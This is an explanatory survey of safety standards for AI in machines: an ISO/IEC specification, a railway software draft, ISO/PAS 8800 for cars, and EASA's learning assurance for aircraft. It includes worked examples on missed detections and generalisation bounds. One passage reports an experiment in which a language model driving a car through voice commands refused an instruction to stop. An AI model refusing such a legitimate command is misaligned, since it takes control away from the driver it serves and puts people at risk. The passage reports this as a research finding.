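In March 2023, before TR 5469 was published, the committee already planned to continue the work as a technical specification, according to Simkin's slides. Unlike a report, a technical specification can contain requirements. The original proposal, shown in BSI's *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, was for a single document of requirements and guidance. The project became ISO/IEC TS 22440. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* records that the single-document version ended in May 2024 and that ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a new project on the same day.

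The specification now has three parts:

- Part 1 will contain the requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page, says that developers should use it together with the functional safety standards that already apply to them.
- Part 2 will give guidance, including on how security threats can affect safety. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists.
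- Part 3 will contain examples. Its comment period closed on 10 April 2026, according to IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, so it was still a draft at that point.

If the plan doesn't change, the maker of the robot's person detector will have to meet IEC 61508 and the additional requirements in Part 1. The published scopes cover the same three uses of AI as TR 5469: inside a safety function, under the protection of a conventional safety function, and as a development tool. The technology classes don't appear in the scopes, so it isn't clear whether the grid will be kept in a document with binding requirements. Class III would be awkward to keep, because developers need requirements they can follow, and nobody yet knows what to require for the cases in Class III.

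### The railway standard

The European railway software standard, EN 50716, lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in its table of architecture techniques. Unlike the entry in IEC 61508, this one is not limited to fault correction. At Basic Integrity, the least demanding level, the row has a dash, which means the standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique.

A draft amendment of April 2026 would keep the row and explain it. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a seller's page that reproduces part of the draft, says the changes would introduce no new technical requirements. The drafters considered it too early to relax the existing provisions because the railway industry has no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying machine learning. National committees had until 26 June 2026 to respond, and publication is planned for April 2027.

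The draft separates the network design and training algorithm from the trained result, much as Salay and colleagues did. Designing the network and writing the training algorithm are "conventional software engineering activities". If the model performs a function with a SIL, the team has to develop both according to EN 50716, and probably the platform that runs the model as well. For the trained result, developers would have to supplement the existing techniques, but the draft doesn't specify what to add.

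It lists four challenges that the drafters are not confident anyone can solve with existing techniques or those in development. Three also appear in the work on ISO 26262: incomplete training data, software that nobody can analyse, and confirming that the model has learned the right function. The fourth is adversarial attacks, in which small changes to an input cause the model to produce wrong outputs.

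These doubts resemble the description of Class III, but the railway drafters apply them to machine learning in general. The two approaches would probably lead to similar conclusions about an obstacle detector on a driverless train, but they differ on something like the reactor's network. The draft says nobody can know what coverage testing achieves on trained software, which is untrue of a network that engineers have tested on every possible input. The drafters might reply that machine learning is useful mainly where engineers cannot fully specify the requirements, and that a function with a formula hardly needs it. Salay and Czarnecki's rule for cars would also favour the formula if a programmed version were acceptable.

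The draft is more permissive about tools. It would limit the table to functions that run on the railway, so the row on machine learning would no longer apply directly to support tools or to the production of source code. A language model that writes test cases or drafts code would come under the standard's rules for support tools instead. Railway software can stay in service for decades, and a supplier may replace its language model several times a year. Teams that use cloud-based tools should therefore record the versions of the underlying models and data, and consider keeping local copies so that they can reproduce the results later.

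## ISO/PAS 8800: the AI element as a category of its own

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which gives the AI parts of a road vehicle their own requirements, lifecycle and evidence. It comes closer than the other car standards to classifying AI as a separate technology. It doesn't replace ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, so the maker of an automated car now has three documents to apply to the same function.

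### A separate working group

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 belong to ISO/TC 22/SC 32, a subcommittee on electrical and electronic components. The subcommittee has separate working groups for functional safety and AI. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) lists the AI group, working group 14, as "Safety and Artificial Intelligence".

ISO has not published its reasons for separating the two, but its original project proposal, *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the aims. The document would "seek to address any gaps in ISO 26262" that affect the safe implementation of AI components. It would also cover supporting processes such as tool qualification, or showing that developers can trust a software tool. The proposal doesn't list the gaps, but the finished specification has an annex for them. ISO's August 2024 draft shows that the annex covers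 Part 4 of ISO 26262, on systems, and Part 6, on software.

According to ISO, national bodies voted on the final draft between 21 August and 16 October 2024. The introduction to the published text, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), explains that ISO considers detailed requirements for the process or the product impossible because AI has so many uses in cars and the technology changes so fast. The specification concentrates instead on principles for building an assurance argument for each project, and it gives developers much less to check off than the tables of techniques in Part 6.

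### AI systems, components and models

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* explains how the definitions in ISO/PAS 8800 nest. An AI system is the part of the vehicle that provides an AI-based function, and contains one or more AI components. An AI component can be an AI model, such as a trained neural network with its weights, or a step that prepares the model's inputs or processes its outputs. "AI element" is the general term, and ISO gives the trained model and the whole AI system as examples.

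A road sign detector shows why the layers are useful. Hawkins (2025) describes one for BSI in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The detector's first stage evens out the light in each camera image, removes noise, and rejects images that are too dark or come from a damaged camera. A network then draws boxes around objects and labels them. The whole chain is the AI system, but only the network is an AI model. The first stage is ordinary code, so a team can specify, review and test it that way.

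### Three causes of harm in one scope

ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". An output insufficiency is an output that isn't good enough for safety even though nothing has malfunctioned. It is the AI element's version of a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448.

Suppose the sign detector misses a stop sign and the car drives through the junction. Low sun may have washed out the image, which makes the miss an output insufficiency. A programmer may have swapped two colour channels in the first stage, which is a systematic error. Or a memory fault may have changed one of the network's weights, which is a random hardware error. The outcome is the same in each case, but under the older standards, ISO 21448 covered the first cause and ISO 26262 covered the other two.

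ISO/PAS 8800 also closes a gap between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on a vehicle's awareness of its surroundings. ISO's example of a system outside ISO 21448 is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance. If the unit's model produces an unsafe output without malfunctioning, neither older standard clearly applies, but ISO/PAS 8800 does.

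There is experimental evidence that the causes are hard to study separately. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, by Skoglund, Warg and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE, reports tests of a neural network that estimates how full a car battery is from its voltage, current and temperature. The researchers fixed single bits of the input numbers at 0 or 1, as a broken sensor might, and compared the estimates with those from clean data. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors and faults in the temperature the smallest, even though fixing bits at 0 changed the temperature readings the most. The harm a hardware fault does therefore depends on what the network learned, and an engineer who looks only at the sensor will misjudge it.

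The specification covers a car's interactions with AI outside the car, such as a roadside camera that reports objects to it, but not how that AI is developed. It gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. It deals mainly with machine learning and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

### What remains of ISO 26262

Hawkins reports that under the specification, developers must still meet the requirements of ISO 26262 to argue that random hardware faults and "classic" systematic faults pose no unreasonable risk. Those requirements cover the processor and ordinary bugs in the code that runs the network. According to Skoglund and colleagues, they also apply to AI components that aren't models, such as the sign detector's first stage.

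| Work | Position under ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis for the vehicle | Outside its scope, so ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 still apply |
| Random hardware faults and ordinary bugs | ISO 26262 still applies |
| Preparing inputs, processing outputs, non-AI monitors | ISO 26262 still applies |
| Development of the AI system and its software | Tailored from Parts 4 and 6 |
| Choice of test cases | Uses the methods in Part 6, such as boundary values |
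| Trust in tools | Extended to the frameworks that developers use to build and train models |
| Requirements, analysis and maintenance of datasets | New |
| A model of how errors arise in AI systems | New |
| Approval of a retrained model before release | New procedure for AI |

Some parts of a neural network belong in the second row and others in the fourth. An annex gives guidance on identifying the software units in a system based on neural networks, which a team presumably must do before deciding what to test under Part 6.

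ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't use the technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469. ISO treats an AI technology as equivalent to Class I where ISO 26262 is sufficient for it.

### From a safety requirement to a retrained model

Hawkins applies most of the lifecycle to the sign detector. The detector is an illustration, but it gives a clearer picture of what a developer has to produce than the official summary does.

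**Requirements.** The work starts with a safety requirement from the vehicle's own analysis, in this case a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins doesn't give the number. Engineers combine it with the camera's frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance, and arrive at three requirements for the detector:

- It must find a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
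- It must avoid reporting a sign that isn't there in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 20 frames a second, the second requirement permits a false sign about every five seconds, so the rest of the car can't act on a single frame.

Each refined requirement must trace either to a requirement from outside the AI system or to a possible cause of the system's insufficiencies. If the AI system meets a requirement only for some inputs, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the larger system. This matters because a detector that works only in light fog may be acceptable in a car designed not to drive in heavy fog.

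Hawkins then translates the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The score must be at least 0.90. A combined score can hide a weakness in one of its parts, so Hawkins requires a justification that 0.90 satisfies all three requirements.

**Technology and architecture.** Developers must justify that the chosen technology can meet the requirements. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki wanted a stricter rule that would require developers to prove that an ordinary program would be inadequate. ISO's rule lets a company use a trained model simply because it performs better.

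Developers must also choose measures that reduce the risk from remaining errors, argue that those measures work, and check how the computer in the car differs from the one used for development. Hawkins's team starts from a network that already worked in an autonomous truck, trains many candidates, and picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. Reusing the truck's network saves a lot of computing, but it also carries over whatever the network learned from the truck's images, and the example contains no requirements for those images.

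The dataset becomes a safety work product, which developers must specify, analyse, check and keep as evidence, as they would a design document. They must look for shortcomings in the data that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and say how they will prevent or limit them. They must also be able to trace the link between data requirements and safety requirements. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that this link should be traceable in both directions. A reviewer who finds too few rainy images can then see which safety requirement is in doubt.

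Hawkins sorts the data requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The target car will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that Britain doesn't use. The team also trains the people who label the images and checks a sample of their work. Images with heavy rain are scarce, so the team uses generative AI to make more and checks a sample of those too.

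Completeness is the hardest of the four. One requirement calls for images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels Hawkins lists for these give 1,728 combinations, or over 74,000 cases across 43 classes of sign, which is more than the number of images in the collection. Many combinations won't occur in practice, but the example shows how easily a reasonable-looking requirement can exceed the available data.

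Verification shows that the AI system meets its own requirements, and validation shows that it does its job within the larger system. People who had no part in development create the verification images, including difficult ones such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. In the test, the selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Beyond that, the team would have to improve the model or negotiate a limit on the fog in which the car may drive.

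Every test case needs a pass or fail criterion. In Hawkins's example, the criterion is a score over many images, so the detector can pass while getting some images wrong. This addresses the problem Salay and Czarnecki found in Part 6, where every failed unit test counted as serious.

The team builds the assurance argument as the work proceeds, which makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on combining numerical targets with qualitative arguments and an annex with an example structure. The argument covers the AI system, so it could serve as one branch of a safety case for the whole vehicle under UL 4600.

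**Monitoring in use.** Developers must plan how they will detect and respond to risks after the car goes on sale. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to the road. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 has a heading for retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, in that order. Skoglund and colleagues give a reason to monitor even a model that never changes: conditions in service may drift away from those in which the battery network's training data was collected.

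### Five misses in a row

Hawkins's first requirement allows the detector to miss 5% of frames. Suppose the car can tolerate four misses in a row, but a fifth leaves it too little room to stop. If each miss is independent of the last, the probability of missing five given frames is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003, or about 3 in 10 million.

Now suppose that each miss makes the next one 50% likely, because the same glare or the same branch is still in the way. The probability becomes

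0.05 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.003, or about 3 in 1,000.

The second figure is 10,000 times the first, yet both detectors can miss 5% of frames on average. The second detector averages 5% if it misses about 2.6% of the frames that follow a correct detection. A test that reports only the average can't distinguish the two detectors, and both meet the requirement as written.

At 50 km/h and 20 frames a second, a detector processes about 115 frames over the last 80 metres before a sign. The independent detector would miss five frames in a row during about one approach in 30,000, and the other during about one in six. A run of misses is less serious at 70 metres than at 30, but one in six is far too many to dismiss.

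So the requirement should limit runs of misses as well as the average. To get the second detector's risk down to 3 in 10 million by improving the average alone, its developers would have to cut the miss rate from one frame in 20 to one in 200,000. Reducing the chance that one miss follows another from 50% to 10% would instead cut the risk by a factor of 625. A second sensor that glare doesn't affect might achieve this, but a faster camera might not, since consecutive images would be even more alike.

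The team also needs recordings of whole approaches, with the frames in order, because a shuffled collection of single images can establish the 5% but can't show how often misses come in runs. It should measure its evidence in approaches rather than frames. About 1,000 approaches without a dangerous run would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3 in 1,000 contain one. Lowering that limit to 3 in 10 million would take about 10 million such approaches. Adding artificial glare to each frame at random will scatter the misses, whereas real glare lasts for seconds and can cause several in a row.

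Somebody must also decide how many dangerous runs are tolerable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that those standards don't provide this breakdown for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and hand back control on request. Hawkins's example supports the objection, since it relies on an earlier analysis for the permitted number of missed signs and gives no value. A supplier can therefore follow the whole lifecycle and still be working towards an error rate that nobody has justified.

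### ISO/TS 5083 and automated driving

ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle's developers and names ISO/TS 5083 as one of the documents they can use for it.

ISO describes Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 as an application of ISO/PAS 8800. Simkin lists the annex under the title "Safety and cybersecurity for AI – application to automated driving systems". ISO/PAS 8800 in turn harmonises concepts from the annex with those in Annex D.2 of ISO 21448. ISO/TS 5083 was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 came out, so the committees were evidently writing both at once. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in any function of the car, including the engine, and Annex B applies it to automated driving.

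### A component with no ASIL

Since the specification was published, people have repeatedly asked when a company has to apply it at all. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, argue that an AI component can have a safety role even if it is rated QM under ISO 26262, which means it needs only ordinary quality management. Many companies assume that a component with this rating has no safety role.

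One example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. The perception system mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the function, and the driver accepts. The possible injuries are severe (S2), and the situation is normally controllable (C2) but rare (E2). This combination gives QM under ISO 26262. If the situation were common (E4), the same severity and controllability would give ASIL B.

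The analysis under ISO 21448 gives the same ratings for severity and controllability but leaves out exposure. Because both ratings are above zero, the developers have to assess the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that ISO/PAS 8800 applies if that risk is too high and the AI contributes to it. Their conclusion is convincing, since a rating that depends on rarity can't show that a component is harmless. But it could bring a great many components into the standard's scope, and they don't estimate the cost.

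They also derive nine requirements for the perception system as a proof of concept. One shows how easily requirements for AI go wrong. It requires at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the system classifies the road five times a second, the rate they set for its confidence score, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the second condition allows one.

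### A monitor around the battery model

Skoglund and colleagues' study of a battery estimator is one of the first published attempts to combine ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262. If the estimator's neural network underestimates the battery's charge, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. They added a simple program without AI that monitors voltage and temperature and blocks estimates that could lead to overheating.

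One proposal uses a "safety cage", which resembles Salay and Czarnecki's safety envelope, as the boundary between the two documents. Developers build the monitor under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800.

The boundary holds only if the monitor catches every dangerous failure. Skoglund and colleagues point out that otherwise the network itself must meet some of the safety requirements. In the experiments, voltage faults disturbed the network most, and the monitor also depends on voltage. If the two share a voltage sensor, one fault could cause errors in both. The study leaves testing the monitor for future work. The network is also an easy case in some respects, since it takes three numerical inputs and estimates a physical quantity.

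### Models that somebody else trained

ISO/PAS 8800 works best for a company that controls its own data and training. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines what happens when a carmaker buys a large language model instead. The AI company chose the training data, most of it text from the web, and the carmaker can't inspect or change it. A requirement to trace the dataset to the car's safety requirements is therefore hard to apply.

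ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as agreement between the system's behaviour, human values and what people intend the system to do. It covers the topic in only a few short sections, which suggest measures such as adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a written specification of values, and reward modelling, in which training steers the model towards outputs that people prefer. A carmaker can test a model it has bought and give it written instructions, but reward modelling is expensive and usually controlled by the AI company.

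The experiment used Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken commands into control commands for the car. Four language models received 30 commands for highway driving, intersections and parking. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some answers took less than a tenth of a second, but some of the more capable models took many seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second.

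The experiment shows that such failures exist, but Feakins and colleagues don't claim to know how common they would be on the road. AI companies have since released newer models than the four tested, and speed in particular may improve. Access to training data, however, depends on what the AI company is willing to disclose. A future version of the specification would have to set duties for suppliers of general-purpose models, or accept evidence that a carmaker can gather without access to the training data.

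These criticisms are about omissions, which no other car standard fills. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares the available documents and finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning, but that the standards together don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

### Plans for a full standard

ISO must replace or withdraw ISO/PAS 8800 by about the end of 2030 because it limits such specifications to six years. It marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, according to its catalogue record. It first planned a new specification in two parts, but abandoned the second, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (ISO, 2026), on 16 March. By then it had already received a proposal for an ISO 8800-2 without "PAS" in its name (ISO, 2026).

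On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects for full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements and the lifecycle for any AI technology and any use in the car. Later parts can add detail for specific methods, such as machine learning. The scope no longer lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and refers only to "AI errors". Hawkins already uses that term for errors from all three causes.

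Working group 14 also began two supporting projects on 2 June 2026. One will apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive examples. The other, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), could help with questions such as how to measure runs of missed frames. Both are technical reports, so neither will set requirements.

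## EASA: assurance of the learning process

Aviation already used development assurance to find errors in requirements, design and implementation when trained models arrived. EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, adapted the idea into learning assurance, which it defines as planned and systematic actions showing that developers have found and corrected errors in "a data-driven learning process". The resulting ML component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise well and be robust.

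A model generalises if it performs well on inputs not in its training data. It is robust if noise or unusual conditions reduce its performance only slightly.

EASA's definition refers to performance, which avoids the dispute in the car standards over whether a missed pedestrian is a fault. Developers correct the mistakes they can find in the data and the training, and the model may still make errors within the limits set by its requirements.

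### Two studies with Daedalean

EASA named learning assurance as one of four building blocks for trustworthy AI in its first AI roadmap, published in 2020, but gave the concept only about a page. The detail came from a partnership with Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft.

The first joint study examined whether neural networks could work in safety-critical avionics, whether anyone could guarantee their performance, and how far existing guidance on aircraft systems and software applied to them. According to EASA, the study produced a 104-page report in March 2020, and an important outcome was a "W-shaped" development process adapted from the V-model. The second study took ten months and produced a 136-page report. EASA (2021) reports that this study established how to implement a finished network on an aircraft's hardware and software, what explainability should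 mean, and how to include neural networks in a safety assessment.

Daedalean's visual landing guidance gave EASA a concrete system to work on. Daedalean, a likely applicant, also helped design the method EASA would use to judge applicants. Other companies could object when EASA released a first draft of its guidance for public comment in April 2021.

The finished Issue 01 of EASA's concept paper, dated December 2021, covered only AI that assists people. Issue 02, dated March 2024, extended the scope to AI that works with people as a team. It also added a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels. Both issues apply only to models that developers have frozen before approval.

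The concept papers are not law, and EASA describes their content as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. They still affect applicants because EASA can apply the objectives to an individual project through a certification review item, a document that records how the applicant and the agency will settle a new issue. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA had already done this with several manufacturers and suppliers, and that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of 2025. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) lists runway overrun warnings as a likely first application, followed by traffic detection.

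### The W-shaped process

The W-shaped process has two rounds of development and verification, one for each V in the W, whereas the V-model has only one. In the first round, developers use the requirements to prepare data, train a model on that data, and verify the model. In the second, they convert the model into a form that can run on the aircraft, then verify the converted model and the component around it.

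Suppose a company is building a system that finds the runway in camera images and shows pilots their position relative to it. The work starts with conventional engineering, in which a system team decides what the pilots need and assigns part of the job to an "AI/ML constituent". EASA uses this term for the trained model together with the ordinary hardware and software that prepare its inputs and process its outputs.

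The developers then write the constituent's requirements, including those for safety, security and data recording, and define its operational design domain. EASA distinguishes this from the operational domain of the whole system, which might specify daylight approaches in certain weather. The constituent's domain adds parameters that only the model's designers need, such as image brightness, contrast and blur from camera vibration. Its ranges can be narrower than the system's if the model performs well only in part of the system's domain. Occasionally they can be wider, because training on a broader range may improve performance.

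In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) observe that EASA makes these domains central to learning assurance but gives developers no further guidance on defining them. They propose a tabular language for writing the definitions and apply it to a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. Their definition was more detailed than others for the same use, but extra detail helps only if it captures the conditions that make the model fail.

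Developers must then specify the accuracy and resolution of the data, how people label it, and how to prevent corruption in storage or transmission. They must be able to trace each piece of data from its origin through every processing step, and show that the dataset is complete and representative. EASA started from ED-76A, an existing aviation standard for processing aeronautical data, but had to add items such as label quality.

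The developers divide the data into three independent sets. They fit the model to the training set, compare candidate models on the validation set, and keep the test set for the end. EASA suggests that a low-criticality application might be allowed some overlap between the test set and the others.

Developers then choose a model type, performance measures and a training environment, and train the model. In the process they may discover new requirements, such as a minimum image contrast for the runway finder. They have to report each "derived" requirement to the system team, which checks whether it affects the safety assessment. Aircraft software developers already do this, but a team working with data is likely to discover more requirements late.

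The developers reach the middle of the W by verifying the trained model on the test set. If it fails on wet runways, they may have to go back and collect more images, and EASA's diagrams include loops for this. Once the model passes, they convert it for the aircraft's computer and test the converted version. They then verify the data and learning again, and finally check that the constituent meets the requirements they received from the system team.

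The ordinary rules for aircraft systems and software still apply around this process, for example to the program that cleans up the camera image. Every part of the system that contains no model follows a conventional V-shaped process alongside the W-shaped one. Developers don't have to trace individual parameters to requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, they must instead document the whole route from raw data to the deployed model, so that an engineer investigating an error can find out which data and training run produced that version.

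### Bounds on generalisation

Some of the objectives have no counterpart for software. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that an assessor can learn almost nothing about a neural network from the usual measures of test coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and one test case can achieve 100% coverage. EASA's objective LM-04 requires developers to quantify how the model will perform on untested inputs, using a figure called a generalisation bound.

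The simplest kind of bound comes from a textbook result, Hoeffding's inequality. If *n* independent test images come from the same distribution as the images in flight, then with probability 1 − δ, the model's true error rate exceeds its measured error rate by no more than

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin ε is about 1.2 percentage points. A runway finder that fails on 1% of the test images would have a true error rate of at most about 2.2%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take 1.5 million images. Some formulas give a smaller margin when errors are rare, but they rely on the same assumptions.

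The formula also shows why the test set must stay separate. If the team tries 1,000 candidate models on the test images and keeps the best, its score may be partly due to luck. The guarantee then has to cover all 1,000 candidates, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1,000/δ) and the margin nearly doubles, to 2.2 points.

A bound derived from the training images instead of a separate test set has to cover every model that training could have produced. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 8 bits, has 2^8,000,000 possible settings. With a million training images, the margin comes to 167 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing it to one point would take about 28 billion images. Theorists have better measures of a model's complexity than a count of its settings, but an applicant would have to show that one of them gives a useful bound for the model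 in question.

Even a tight bound applies only to the conditions sampled. If all the test images come from dry runways, the formula gives the error rate only for dry runways. Images from one approach also resemble each other, so 10,000 frames from 50 landings provide much less information than 10,000 independent images.

EASA commissioned research on these problems through the EU-funded Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project. A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and the software company Numalis carried out the work. EASA (2024) describes two years of research on whether data is representative, what can guarantee generalisation, and how robust models and learning algorithms are. The consortium tried methods and tools on aviation examples and proposed a practical development pipeline based on the W-shaped process. EASA used early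 findings in Issue 02, which still states that methods of compliance are not yet available for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels of criticality.

The aircraft's safety assessment must also account for the model's error rate. Existing practice assigns failure probabilities only to hardware. For a trained model, EASA wants analysts to define performance measures, identify sources of uncertainty, and consider what happens when inputs fall outside the design domain. The goal is a risk no higher than that of an equivalent conventional system. This is sensible, but some of the functions for which companies most want machine learning have no conventional equivalent.

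### From the training computer to the aircraft

Developers train a model on powerful computers, often with software that would not be used in an aircraft. The aircraft's computer has less memory and processing power, so they may have to change the model to run on it, commonly by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, which are about 0.0078 apart if they are spaced evenly between −1 and 1. A parameter of 0.0123 would then be rounded to 0.0157. Rounding one parameter this way is harmless, but rounding a million can change the model's output in borderline cases.

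According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Objective LM-06 requires developers to document such conversions and show that they don't degrade the model's behaviour. The nearest equivalent in ordinary software is compilation, which is supposed to translate a program into machine code without changing its meaning. Shrinking a network, however, deliberately replaces it with a slightly different function.

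Equal average scores don't show that a converted model behaves like the original. If each is wrong on 1% of images, they may be wrong on the same images, or they may give different answers on as many as 2%, with the converted model failing on images the original got right. Developers should therefore compare the two models image by image, and look most closely at the cases that matter most for safety.

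The evidence also depends on the aircraft's hardware and software platform. If either the hardware or the software changes, the developers have to analyse which objectives they must meet again.

Developers need to qualify the training software only if they claim credit for it, which they can avoid by relying on tests of the finished model. EASA (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI-based tools in aviation organisations. A tool might not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people use the output in safety-related work without such a check.

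### What the technique decides and what the human's role decides

EASA classifies AI in two ways, which its documents use together. The first is by how engineers made the component. A component that contains a trained model is an AI/ML constituent, and its developers must meet the obligations described so far: data requirements, separate data sets, a generalisation bound and a faithful conversion.

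The other classification describes how authority is divided between the system and its user. In Issue 02, it has three levels, each with two parts.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Highlights other aircraft on a display |
| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Full | Suggests a radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Continues a landing or goes around, while the pilot can override it |
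| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, sharing tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and a person can step in when alerted | Limited | Drones in a fleet watched by one operator |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody supervising | None | A drone that nobody monitors |

By 2026 EASA also listed a Level 0, for AI that processes information without dealing with a user or affecting a decision.

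The level mainly determines the duties towards people. At Level 1, the system must give users explanations they can understand in time to use. Level 2 adds objectives for teamwork. A virtual co-pilot at Level 2B must communicate with the pilot, share an understanding of the situation and hand tasks back and forth. The developer must also assess whether pilots will lose skills they no longer practise, and EASA expects a more stringent analysis at 2B than at 2A. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that some of the ethics objectives apply from Level 1 and others only from Level 2.

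If the runway finder only displays information, it is at Level 1A. If the company connects the same network to the autopilot so that it can fly the approach while the pilot watches, the system moves to Level 2A and must meet more objectives concerning the pilot, although the network's parameters haven't changed. Its failures may also become more dangerous, which would raise its development assurance level and make the learning assurance stricter. EASA adjusts the depth of its objectives by both AI level and criticality, so the two schemes overlap.

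Issue 02 assigns an AI level only to systems that contain a trained model. Conventional autoland equipment can land an airliner by itself but has no AI level because people wrote its rules, while a network that only suggests a radio frequency has one. The levels therefore can't serve as a general measure of automation. They are more useful for deciding what a pilot needs from a system whose behaviour may be hard to predict.

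Applicants classify a system once, by the greatest authority it can have, and choose the higher level if in doubt. This prevents them from claiming Level 1 for a system that usually advises but sometimes acts. EASA also warns against classifying a system's tiny functions separately, since a low-level step that no pilot would supervise could then look like advanced automation.

### The exclusion of levels A and B

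In Issue 02, EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning only if the AI/ML constituent contains no item at item development assurance level (IDAL) A or B. It limits unsupervised learning to level D. Level A is for items whose failure could be catastrophic, and B for those whose failure could be hazardous, for example by seriously injuring a few people on board. Level C is for major failures and D for minor ones.

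EASA's reasons are that there is little operating experience with its guidance and that applicants have no accepted way to meet some of the most demanding objectives. Testing alone would fall far short for the most serious failures. Under guidance for large aeroplanes, catastrophic failures should generally occur less than once in a billion flight hours, hazardous ones less than once in ten million, and major ones less than once in 100,000. By the formula that ISO 21448 uses for test driving, demonstrating these rates with 95% confidence would take about three billion, 30 million and 300,000 flight hours, respectively, without a failure. Testing for 300,000 hours would be expensive but conceivable, especially with recorded data, while the rates for hazardous and catastrophic failures would need a different kind of evidence.

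To close a possible way around the first restriction, EASA also bars designers from developing an item inside an AI/ML constituent at a lower level because another, independent item protects against its failure. Existing guidance sometimes allows this reduction elsewhere in aircraft design. For example, if a catastrophic accident requires two independent items to fail, one may be developed at level A and the other at C, or both at B. Bezzecchi and colleagues read EASA's restriction broadly, to mean that a model cannot be developed at a lower level on the grounds that it is only one part of a larger system.

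On that reading, a company can't pair a level C network with a conventional level A monitor for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. The network itself would need level A, and EASA wouldn't accept a level A network. Car engineers rely on this kind of design when they put a programmed safety envelope around a trained planner.

EASA's rule may exclude some safe designs, such as a network whose outputs can all be checked by a simple program. But without the rule, EASA would have to judge, with little experience, whether a monitor is as independent as its designers believe. EASA intends to revisit the rule as experience grows.

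### The AI Act and the rule proposal

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gave EASA a reason to turn guidance into rules. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules have to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI (Chapter III, Section 2). Those requirements don't apply directly to aircraft, so EASA has to write its own version.

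*Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for this work (task RMT.0742), bases the rules on Issue 02 and lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend. They cover areas from aircraft design to pilot licensing and ground handling.

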